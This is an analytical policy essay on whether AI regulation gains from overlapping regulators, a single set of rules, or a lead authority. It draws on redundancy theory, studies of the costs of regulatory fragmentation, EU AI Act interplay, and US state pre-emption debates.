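These arguments rest on theory and analogy rather than measurements of harm from AI, and they combine two kinds of protection. Landau's comes from several checks on the same system. Ostrom's comes largely from separate authorities trying different rules in different places, which protects a region even if nobody checks anything twice. One kind can lead to the other. If the triage vendor sells the same version of its tool everywhere, an EU assessment could protect patients in Colorado even if American law requires no test of the tool's accuracy, but it might not if the vendor makes a separate American version.

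The protection Ostrom described also depends on harm becoming visible fairly soon and staying roughly where it started. Ostrom noted that people learn slowly from trial and error when an action's effects appear after a long delay, and that local groups struggle to manage a resource that extends beyond their borders. Hospitals that use triage tools under different rules could compare their error rates within months. Local experiments are much less suitable for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a lenient jurisdiction's mistake can harm people everywhere.

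### What three checks can catch

A simple model shows how much protection Landau's kind of overlap could provide. Suppose each check misses a hazard with probability *m*, independently of the others. Then the probability that all *n* checks miss it is *m*ⁿ. If each check misses 30% of hazards, three checks together miss 0.3³ = 2.7%. Three mediocre regulators would together catch 97.3% of hazards, which is probably more than any real agency could catch alone.

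Now suppose that a share *c* of hazards is a common blind spot, which every check misses for the same reason. Let *c* be 0.2, and keep each check's overall miss rate at 0.3. Each check must then miss some proportion *q* of the other 80% of hazards, such that

0.2 + 0.8 × *q* = 0.3

so *q* is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. Each check is now quite good at finding the hazards it is able to find. Three checks together miss the whole blind spot, plus the few other hazards that get past all of them:

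0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2 + 0.0016 ≈ 0.20

The table gives the number of hazards missed out of 1,000.

| Number of checks | Missed if the checks are independent | Missed with a 20% common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 212.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 201.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 200.2 |

A fourth check catches about 19 more hazards per 1,000 if the checks are independent, but only between one and two more if they all share the blind spot. Adding more checks with that blind spot could never bring the total missed below 200. The same limit applies to online services. Brooker (2023) points out that adding machines makes a service dramatically more reliable only if the machines fail independently. If they all sit in one data centre, the service can't be available more often than the data centre is.

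The fourth rule helps much more if it leads someone to look for hazards the others overlook. If the fourth checker also misses 30% of hazards, but its misses are unrelated to the other checkers' blind spot, it would catch about 141 of the 202 that remain. Even a poor checker that misses 70% of every kind of hazard would catch about 60. How a new layer of rules differs from the existing checks therefore matters more to a legislator considering it than how strict it is.

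No one has measured *c* for AI regulators, and the case for overlap is much stronger if *c* is small. If the blind spot covers only 2% of hazards, about 4% of hazards get past all three checks, compared with 30% for a single check.

Comparing the reviewers' findings won't reveal the blind spot either. With the figures above, two reviewers would each find 700 of 1,000 hazards, and about 612 would be on both lists. The overlap method from the first section would give an estimated total of 700 × 700 ÷ 612.5 = 800. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed about a dozen hazards, when they had missed more than 200. Accidents after release, or a check that uses a different method, could expose the blind spot.

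The model is based on the number of checks, and a second law does not always add one. In the EU, the triage tool falls under two laws, but one notified body assesses it against both. If that body overlooks a hazard, the second law does not provide another reviewer before the tool is sold. Similarly, if two authorities accept compliance with the same harmonised standard as evidence of safety, both are likely to miss a hazard that the standard omits. If every authority relies on the vendor's technical file, none will find a problem in the underlying AI model that the vendor cannot see. Hazards in the most capable models may also go unnoticed, depending on how independent the checks on their developers are.

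### Sagan's objections

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that an extra check can do harm, whereas in the model it is at worst useless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

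One is that an added component can itself cause the whole system to fail. In the extracts that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan compares aircraft with different numbers of engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too, for example through fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple), it has a 4% chance of destroying the plane and a 6% chance of merely stopping. A single-engine plane then crashes 10% of the time. With two engines, the figure falls to about 8%, because one can usually keep the plane in the air if the other stops. With three, it rises to almost 12%, because there are more engines that could disable the others. At realistic failure rates the percentages are tiny, but two engines are still safest. Boeing made a similar calculation when it chose two engines for the 777.

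Each new guard at a nuclear site adds to the risk that one of them secretly works for the attackers, much as each extra engine adds to the risk of an engine fire. Sharing confidential information with more AI regulators may create a similar risk. If five authorities hold details of a developer's security weaknesses, a thief could steal them from any of the five.

Guards may also rely on one another. Unlike engines, people may work less carefully when they know that others are doing the same job. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, though one crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have found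 it. Regulators could behave the same way if each expects another to act.

Sagan's third reason is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber ring would seal the joint if the first leaked, but the cold weakened both rings. Other accounts emphasise pressure to launch, or NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults, so it's unclear how much the backup mattered. In AI, a developer might release a model sooner because an outside institute had also tested it, or a nurse might question the triage tool's advice less often because a regulator had certified it.

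Norman adds that diligent staff get around safeguards that stop them from working, for example by propping open locked doors and writing down long passwords. If several authorities each require a hospital to keep its own log of the same AI decision, busy staff may start filling in all of them without much thought, and the logs would then give only the appearance of compliance.

### How strong are these effects?

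The size of these effects matters more than whether they exist, but there is little data on it. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's figures for guards who rely on one another depend heavily on one assumption. Sagan started with a single guard who is 75% effective and, for each guard added, subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness. If each guard has an independent chance of stopping an attack, the group is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and its effectiveness falls to zero with six.

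Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15%. The group's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the group's effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there over the range Bunn plotted. Bunn found multiplication more plausible, because experienced operators around the world employ large guard forces and presumably don't believe that their guards become useless after the first handful.

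More guards can also make each one more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. They might stay if there were more of them. A larger force can also adopt a two-person rule, so that nobody performs a critical task alone, which limits the damage one traitor can do. Similarly, a regulator might be more willing to challenge a powerful company when another authority is also investigating it.

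Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that shared causes of failure could make hiring more guards backfire. The effect was worse when guards relied on one another. Overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the site more vulnerable to a shared failure, much as in Sagan's account of Challenger. In an earlier version of the paper, the result arises because the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which makes it easier for infiltrators to get in. The simulation is therefore better evidence against adding guards without adding supervision than against adding guards at all. Regulators could run into the same problem if governments create new AI authorities faster than they can find people able to evaluate AI. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that fragmented institutions must each invest in the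 same scarce machine-learning experts.

All of this evidence comes from nuclear security and spaceflight, and regulators differ from guards in ways that affect the comparison. Regulators rarely have to act within minutes, and they can read one another's reports. They also usually have their own legal duties, which may make it harder to leave a job to someone else.

Bunn recommended using practice attacks to replace assumptions with data. American nuclear sites already stage these, with attackers and defenders using equipment similar to laser tag. AI authorities could similarly plant known faults in a test system and have several reviewers examine it separately. This would show how many faults each reviewer misses and how often they all miss the same ones, at least for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

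### Designing checks that differ

Defenders of overlap can accept much of what Sagan says and reply that governments can choose regulators that are unlikely to fail together. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, distinguish between assigning a task to identical units and assigning it to different kinds of units. Their example of the second is the American nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Each could devastate the Soviet Union by itself, and a weakness in one would not necessarily affect the others. But in the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each built a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general described as "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute that duplication to the services' desire to expand. Regulators want larger budgets too, so a government can't assume that two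 agencies working on the same risk will approach it differently.

Checks on the triage tool could use different methods. A notified body might review the vendor's clinical evidence, a government laboratory might run the tool on cases the vendor has never seen, and a hospital might compare the tool's advice with what later happened to its patients. The laboratory could find errors that don't show up in the vendor's own test data, and the hospital might notice that an update to the underlying model had made the tool worse.

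The regulators could also use different information. The AI Office can obtain documents from the model's developer, device authorities receive reports of injuries, and a data protection authority can examine how a company handled patients' records. If all three received only the vendor's summary, they would lose much of this advantage.

Those who check a product also have different incentives, so one kind of pressure is unlikely to keep all of them quiet about a fault. A vendor pays its notified body and may be able to choose another, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. A public authority doesn't depend on the vendor's fees in the same way, but it may fear a political fight with a large employer. A lawyer for an injured patient gains by finding the fault, though only after the injury.

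Using different kinds of regulators helps most against blind spots they would otherwise share. It helps less when regulators rely on one another, although requiring each to submit its findings before seeing the others' could reduce that problem. It does little to prevent overconfidence, since a company may feel even safer if several different experts have approved its product.

Landau's argument is also in tension with Ostrom's. Authorities learn from one another by sharing results and copying successful rules, but copying makes their checks more alike and spreads mistakes along with good ideas. They could reduce this risk by sharing accident reports and test results freely while keeping their own ways of testing. That would be more expensive than adopting a single standard, and companies would have to satisfy more than one kind of test.

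### The cost of several vetoes

Besides missing hazards, regulators also reject safe products, and this becomes more common when a company needs every authority's approval. Suppose each of three authorities wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, independently of the others. A safe system passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so 27.1% of safe systems fail at least once. With four authorities the figure is 34.4%.

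Requiring fewer approvals reduces wrong refusals but lets more dangerous systems through. The next table assumes that each authority independently misses 30% of dangerous systems.

| Approvals needed from three authorities | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 65.7% | 0.1% |

Giving each of three authorities a veto may be justified if a mistake could kill thousands of people. It is harder to justify for a triage tool that would help nurses recognise serious illness sooner, because patients also suffer when a good tool arrives late. Three vetoes work worst when the authorities miss many of the same dangerous systems. If all three miss the same 20% of dangerous systems, requiring all their approvals reduces the share of dangerous systems approved only from 30% with one authority to about 20%, while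 the share of safe systems refused still rises from 10% to 27.1%.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that dispersed veto points also make a system harder to capture, because a company would have to win over several authorities instead of one. Cihon and colleagues agree that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, but point out that powerful players can better afford to send representatives to every forum. A small vendor might therefore have much more trouble than a large developer getting three approvals, even if its product were just as safe.

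Many overlapping rules don't create vetoes. The ICO did not have to approve Grok before its release, and a hospital's error report doesn't automatically take the triage tool off the market. An authority that investigates after release, or passes its findings to whoever decides on approval, can still catch hazards that others missed. Its false alarms take time to investigate, but they don't have to keep a safe product from patients.

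## The case for one set of rules

An extra rule creates work for a company even when it gives nobody a veto. The company has to find out whether the rule applies, assign staff to it, collect evidence and keep that evidence up to date. Already following a similar rule may save less work than expected, because the second authority often has its own definitions, forms and deadlines. The protection added by each further check can also shrink quickly. In the earlier example with a 20% common blind spot, a second check caught 87.5 more hazards per 1,000, but a third caught only about 11.

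People who favour a single set of rules think most real overlap resembles that third check. They would rather have one well-written rule and one authority with enough experts to enforce it. They consider inconsistent rules worse than duplicate ones, because a company must also pay people to work out how the definitions differ, and its engineers may not know which version to build for. A single rule is also easier to correct, since legislators have only one text to amend if it misses a hazard. There is good evidence that overlap is expensive, but much weaker evidence that it adds little protection, because the main studies were not about safety.

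### Duplicate duties in EU law

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the AI Act fits with the GDPR and with EU laws on data sharing, online platforms and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's industry committee requested the study with the competitiveness of Europe's AI industry in mind, so the researchers looked mainly for ways the laws slow companies down when combined. They worked from legal texts and published literature, not from accident records or companies' own accounts.

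Their clearest example of duplication is that some organisations must write two impact assessments for one system, one on privacy and one on fundamental rights, under different procedures and for different authorities. The GDPR and the AI Act also define "high risk" differently. Under the GDPR, it depends on how likely and severe the harm is in the particular case, while the AI Act relies mostly on lists of products and uses. The same system can therefore be high-risk under one law but not the other.

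Updates make this harder. Suppose a public employer buys an AI recruitment tool and writes both assessments, and the provider later changes the tool substantially. The provider must then repeat its conformity assessment. But according to Graux and colleagues, neither law makes clear whether the employer must also redo its two assessments, even though it did not make the change and may not understand it. If every employer using the tool redoes them, they repeat one another's work and may reach different conclusions, but if none does, the assessments are soon out of date.

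Record-keeping and transparency duties overlap in a similar way. The GDPR requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data, and the AI Act requires automatic logs and technical documentation, so a company may keep two sets of records for much the same purpose. Both laws also entitle people to information about automated decisions. A rejected job applicant might receive two notices about the same tool and have two rights to an explanation.

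In one case the duties conflict. The GDPR lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, but the data may have become part of a model's weights or sit in logs that the AI Act requires the company to keep. Graux and colleagues conclude that companies often cannot carry out such requests in practice. Merging the laws would not make data easier to remove from a trained model, but legislators would have to decide whether deletion or traceability matters more.

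The study concludes that many of the duties "can be reasonably justified in isolation". Problems arise when they all apply to the same company at once. Legislators drafted each law for its own problem, without common principles, and small European firms are less able than multinationals to afford the expertise needed to work out the combined effect.

Some proposed remedies need no new legislation. Data protection authorities and the AI Office could issue joint guidance and a shared template for the two assessments, and authorities could accept each other's documents. The EU's 2026 amendment partly adopted this idea by letting organisations reuse a privacy assessment. With modest changes to the law, the EU could also exempt standard uses of AI from some duties if the user takes specified precautions. A much more radical long-term proposal is for the EU to move, over perhaps twenty years, to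 general laws for all digital technology, with no separate AI Act and preferably one digital regulator in each country.

Graux and colleagues call that ideal naive in the short or medium term. They present their recommendations as points for reflection, because the AI Act is too new for anyone to know its effects, and warn that harmonising it with the GDPR could reduce the differences between the protections each law offers. Their study therefore makes a stronger case for coordinating the rules than for removing any of them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a workshop, found a similar mix of broad support for the Act's aims and concern about putting it into practice, but the sample is too small to show how common either view is.

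### What overlap costs American companies

Graux and colleagues identify duplicate duties but don't estimate their cost. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) estimates what companies in the United States pay when several federal agencies oversee the same issue, which it calls fragmentation, though it is also overlap. The data cover publicly traded companies in general, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation.

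They started with the Federal Register, the daily publication in which federal agencies print their rules, proposals and notices. Software sorted the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, the researchers calculated each agency's share of the words, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1:

fragmentation of a topic = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

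If one agency writes everything on a topic, the score is 0. If one agency writes 95% and another writes 5%, the score is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. An even split between two agencies gives 0.5. Nuclear materials and aviation inspections were among the least fragmented topics, at 0.34 to 0.38, while freedom of information scored about 0.95.

The researchers then ran the same software on companies' annual reports to see how much each topic mattered to each company. A company that devotes 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.4, and 40% to a topic scoring 0.9, has an exposure of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. The published study covers 60,573 company-years, according to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues.

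Finally, they tested whether a company did worse than others in its industry in the year after its exposure rose. They adjusted for the company's size, the number of topics its business touched and the volume of regulation on those topics. The results in the table come from the December 2022 version of the paper (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022). A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ. Competitors are companies that describe similar products in their annual reports.

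| Outcome in the following year | Change linked to a rise of one standard deviation in exposure |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs, relative to assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Profit, relative to assets | Down 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Growth in sales | 4.2% slower |
| Growth in assets | 5.7% slower |
| Competitors newly listed on the stock market | 0.67 fewer |
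| Competitors in total | 6.1 fewer |

These effects are small compared with the differences between companies, but they are not small in dollar terms. The effect on overhead is about one cent per dollar of assets, or some $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. That cost comes from a modest rise in exposure, roughly what would happen if a topic filling a tenth of the annual report went from a 75–25 split between two agencies to an equal split among three.

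The cost is large for such a modest change, so the measure might also be picking up something else, such as a company moving into a new business. The researchers checked for this by leaving out companies whose operations had changed substantially, and the results held. They also matched companies to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the method itself wasn't producing the pattern. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that more agencies may become involved in an area because something has gone wrong there. Average exposure rose by almost seven percentage points in 2008–2010, during and after the financial crisis. Comparing companies within the same industry and year removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it.

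Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute more of the cost to inconsistency than to redundancy. They looked at documents that several agencies had written together, assuming that co-authors rarely contradict one another. Most effects were weaker for companies whose business mainly concerned the topics of those documents. For overhead, the estimate in the 2022 version fell by about a fifth, from 0.545 to 0.432. Coordination therefore seems to help, but most of the overhead cost of answering to several agencies remains. The test is indirect because they did not check the rules themselves for contradictions. A study of takeovers, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, also attributes friction to conflicts between rules rather than their strictness.

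The published study also found that federal officials were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise, so some overlap may result more from career incentives than from public need. But companies facing more fragmented oversight also spent less on lobbying, probably because they had no single agency to concentrate on. This fits the argument that divided authority is harder for industry to capture.

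### Can higher costs make people less safe?

None of these outcomes measures safety, and the researchers caution against treating their results as conclusive evidence on how well federal regulation works. Some of the costs they measured may have paid for protection. If a second agency's rule leads a company to hire an engineer who finds a dangerous fault, the engineer's salary adds to the company's costs and can lower its measured productivity, but the data don't include the injuries prevented. Kalmenovitz and colleagues could therefore have found the same results whether the additional oversight saved many lives or none.

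The estimate is still useful for working out how much harm the extra oversight must prevent to justify its cost. At $10 million a year, it would pay for itself if it prevented one $100 million accident every ten years. That seems unlikely for a maker of office furniture, but oversight of a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid could easily meet that threshold, provided the second authority can find problems the first would miss.

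Supporters of a single set of rules reply that the costs of complying with several can themselves reduce safety. A company with lower profits has less money for testing, and its staff may spend time on reports that they would otherwise spend on security. This argument is plausible for a small vendor with one safety engineer, but less convincing for a large developer, which could just as easily spend the savings on more computing power or a faster release.

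Complicated rules could also do harm by keeping new makers of triage tools out of the market. Hospitals would then depend on a handful of products, and a fault in one would reach more patients. One of the excluded companies might have built a safer tool. But some of them would have been careless, and an authority can examine five companies more thoroughly than fifty. Less competition might also ease the pressure on frontier developers to release models early. The number of companies alone is not enough to tell whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

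Evidence from finance is mixed. GFMA (2025), which represents the financial industry, argues that fragmented regulation puts the resilience of the financial system at risk, but its members would benefit from simpler rules whether or not that is true. *Fragmentation in global financial markets*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that fragmentation sometimes reduces financial stability, sometimes increases it, and sometimes does it no clear harm. The paper is more about divided markets than divided regulators, so it is only loosely relevant to AI. It does show that an arrangement can make business less efficient without making it less safe.

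Overlap may also improve companies' conduct in areas that the extra agency does not oversee. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) found that publicly traded American companies with more fragmented oversight paid higher effective tax rates. Perhaps scrutiny from one agency makes it harder to hide things from another, though companies dealing with several regulators may just have less time for tax planning. If the first explanation is right, a triage vendor that must open its files to a device authority might also take more care with patients' data. However, the study measured taxes, not safety, and none of the studies in this group compared accidents before and after a second regulator arrived.

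### Overriding state AI laws in the United States

In the United States, the dispute over a single set of rules is mainly about whether federal law should pre-empt state laws. A developer generally trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a different version for each state. If fifty states each require their own audit, the developer must either prepare for all of them or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which lets that state's legislature set policy for the rest. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, so a strict state can't protect its residents from a model developed in a lenient one. These points make a reasonable safety case for a national standard, as well as an economic one. Kalmenovitz and colleagues counted only federal agencies, so their figures don't help settle how much money a national standard would save.

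President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order relied on lawsuits and money because a president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state's statute.

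In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy statement on the issue. The FTC argues that federal regulation already overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. If courts agreed, some state rules would lose their force even if Congress passed no new law.

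No court has settled the matter. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge ruled. The suits may have contributed to that decision, although Colorado had amended the law before. In late November it was unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a ruling before Congress acted.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more balanced exchange in a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected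 the draft within hours, even though Trahan had helped write it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The sponsors then drew a narrower bill from it, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July. The Act would require frontier developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties varying by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. States could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they would keep their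 general laws, their rules for organisations that use AI, and their protections for children.

This division makes sense if the risks of a model are national while many of the risks of using it are local. Colorado could still regulate how a hospital uses a triage tool, for example, while federal law governed how the developer tested the underlying model. But Congress has still not passed a pre-emption statute. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to remain after the election but thinks a federal standard could follow.

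The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed the administration at each step. It argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, and it called the White House framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

That complaint reflects the main weakness in the case for pre-emption, which is that displacing a state law removes a duplicate only if a federal rule covers the same risk at least as well. Otherwise it leaves a gap. For instance, if a court struck down California's law on safety frameworks and Congress had not replaced it, developers' safety promises would become voluntary again. Colorado's experience is similar, even though no one formally pre-empted its law. The impact assessments that the state abandoned would not have duplicated any federal review of triage tools that the FDA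 exempts.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem for the biggest developers, because it limits what states can do but also imposes federal duties on the same subjects. For other companies, the effect depends on how courts read "developer". If the term includes a vendor that adapts someone else's model, the bill might exempt that vendor from state rules without subjecting it to the federal ones, which were written for a handful of large companies.

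In November, Trahan proposed a different solution called floor pre-emption, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep rules that protect people more. This would prevent the gap, but it gives up much of the uniformity that made pre-emption attractive, since a developer would still have to follow every stricter state's rules. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose federal law gives developers three days to report any serious incident, while a state allows only one day but covers fewer kinds of incident. It isn't obvious which protects people more. States could avoid many such disputes by adopting the federal definitions and forms and adding only the extra duties they want. This would also reduce the inconsistency that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found so expensive.

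## The case for a lead authority

Under floor pre-emption, someone would have to decide which of two laws protects people more. Overlapping rules raise many such questions, and often nobody has the authority to answer them. People who want a lead authority see this lack of authority as the main problem with fragmentation. They complain that the public gets too little protection, whereas supporters of a single set of rules complain mostly about cost and confusion. Supporters of a lead authority may even want more rules, as long as one body monitors how the rules work together and can settle conflicts.

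Suppose a developer updates a model used by a hospital, an insurer and a landlord, and the new version gives less weight to messages with grammatical mistakes. The hospital's triage tool then ranks some immigrants too low, the insurer's assistant plays down their claims, and the landlord's software delays their repairs. Each regulator receives a few reports of what looks like a local fault. Only a body that saw all the reports would have reason to suspect the model. Another regulator with an equally narrow view wouldn't help, and merging the laws would help only if someone also had the job of comparing the reports.

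### A conflict between two treaties

Cihon and colleagues describe a conflict between two environmental treaties that no central body could settle. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a replacement in products such as refrigerators. HFCs leave the ozone layer intact but are potent greenhouse gases, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol included them among the gases whose emissions rich countries promised to limit. The UN Environment Programme could not impose a solution, because environmental treaties are not required to defer to it when they overlap. Governments did not agree to negotiate over HFCs until 2015. A year later they adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which reduces the use of HFCs over several decades.

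The HFC case is good evidence that two institutions can each do their own job and still leave a harm unaddressed, but it is weaker evidence for a central authority. Many of the chemicals that HFCs replaced were even worse for the climate, so the Montreal Protocol reduced warming overall, and its own members eventually fixed the problem. A central body might have acted sooner, but it would have needed support from much the same governments.

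### Six criteria for a central body

Cihon and colleagues judged the idea of one international AI institution on six criteria.

A central body can have more political power than a fragmented set of institutions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, discusses issues that cut across many institutions but has no mandate to negotiate agreements. The WTO's influence may have harmed the environment, however, and a powerful AI body whose main aim was trade could similarly discourage safety rules elsewhere.

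Centralisation is also more efficient and makes it easier to take part. Governments have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, often with separate meetings, reports and secretariats, and countries with few diplomats struggle to keep up. Campaign groups have the same difficulty with AI meetings spread around the world. Large AI companies can afford to attend, and if nobody is there to challenge them, their expert advice is more likely to serve their own interests.

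Central institutions, however, are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If an AI treaty that took as long entered into force today, negotiations would have begun in 2015, before modern large language models existed. Established institutions can also be hard to change. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless members renew them.

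A central body also has to choose between having many members and having strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway. The countries that lead in AI are among those most reluctant to accept global limits on it. Separate agreements on narrow subjects, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons, might attract some of them even if a comprehensive treaty would not.

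Whether a central AI body would help with forum shopping depends on its design. Cihon and colleagues use the term for any move between institutions, including a move to a more demanding one. Rich countries pushed talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners and some governments left slow UN weapons talks to negotiate the treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines. A central AI body strong enough to prevent the first kind of move might also prevent the second.

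Policy coordination also depends on design. A central body makes contradictory mandates less likely, but separate institutions can also learn to work together. For example, a general trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones eventually came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also suggest that the real obstacle may be geopolitics, which a new institution would not remove. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps without being told to.

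The cases were chosen to illustrate what can happen, so they don't show how often it happens. They also all concern relations between states. Within one country or the EU, a legislature can create a lead authority by majority vote, bind every company in the market and amend the design later. That makes the objections about slowness and breadth much weaker, and the case for a lead authority stronger.

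### Ways to lead without taking over

A legislature can put someone in overall charge without abolishing existing authorities. The mildest option is a coordinator that can convene and advise them but not command them. The UN's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, has this role, and its tasks have included drafting a UN-wide strategy on AI capacity building. A coordinator might have caught the fault with grammatical mistakes, since that only required comparing the reports and alerting the regulators. It would not have been enough for HFCs, because governments had known about that conflict for years but had not decided how to resolve it.

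Another option is deference, in which one authority accepts another's rules or findings as sufficient. The AI Act already does this for some cybersecurity and banking requirements. The European Union's July 2026 amendment adds a version for AI built into very large online platforms, where assessment of the AI starts from the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act.

Deference saves work without putting anyone in overall charge, but its value depends on the quality of the assessment that the second authority accepts. X's published risk reports never assessed Grok, so an authority that relied on them would have learned nothing about Grok's image tool. The amendment guards against this by preserving the AI Office's power to investigate for itself. For deference to protect people, the second authority needs to keep such a power and use it occasionally, even when the paperwork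 looks complete.

A legislature can also name a lead regulator that makes the decisions and consults the others. The EU has done this for part of the AI market.

### The EU AI Office as a lead regulator

The AI Office gained exclusive authority on 2 August 2026 over AI built into very large platforms and over most AI systems from the same company or corporate group as their model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Office can inspect premises, question staff, order access to an AI system and remove it from the market. It can also fine companies, make their commitments legally binding, and charge those that refuse to cooperate up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay.

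Other authorities remain involved. Before the Office restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the national authority for that market. A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't. Companies that the Office supervises report serious incidents directly to it, and the Office passes the information to the authority in the company's home country.

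Grok shows what this arrangement can add. Ofcom had little power over the standalone chatbot, but the AI Office should be able to supervise both it and Grok on X, because xAI makes the standalone service and the model behind it. The Office also enforces the EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A company may not offer an AI system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. Protection grew because the EU added a rule and gave one body the job of enforcing it, which supporters of fewer rules would not necessarily have chosen. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether it will reduce the number of such images.

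However, the Office leads in only part of the field. National authorities still supervise AI in medical devices and other regulated products, in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and in the courts. They also supervise many systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, and generally oversee organisations that only use another company's AI. This division makes sense, since a device regulator knows more about hospitals than the AI Office does. But injury reports about the triage tool go to device authorities, so the Office depends on them to notice a fault in the underlying model and report it.

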